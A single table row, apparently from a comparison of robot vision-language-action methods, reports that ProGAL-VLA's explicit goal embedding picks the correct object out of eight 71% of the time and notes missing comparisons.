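| Explicit goal embedding (ProGAL-VLA) | Picks the right object from eight 71% of the time | Probably, but no comparison with the scene alone found | None found | None found |
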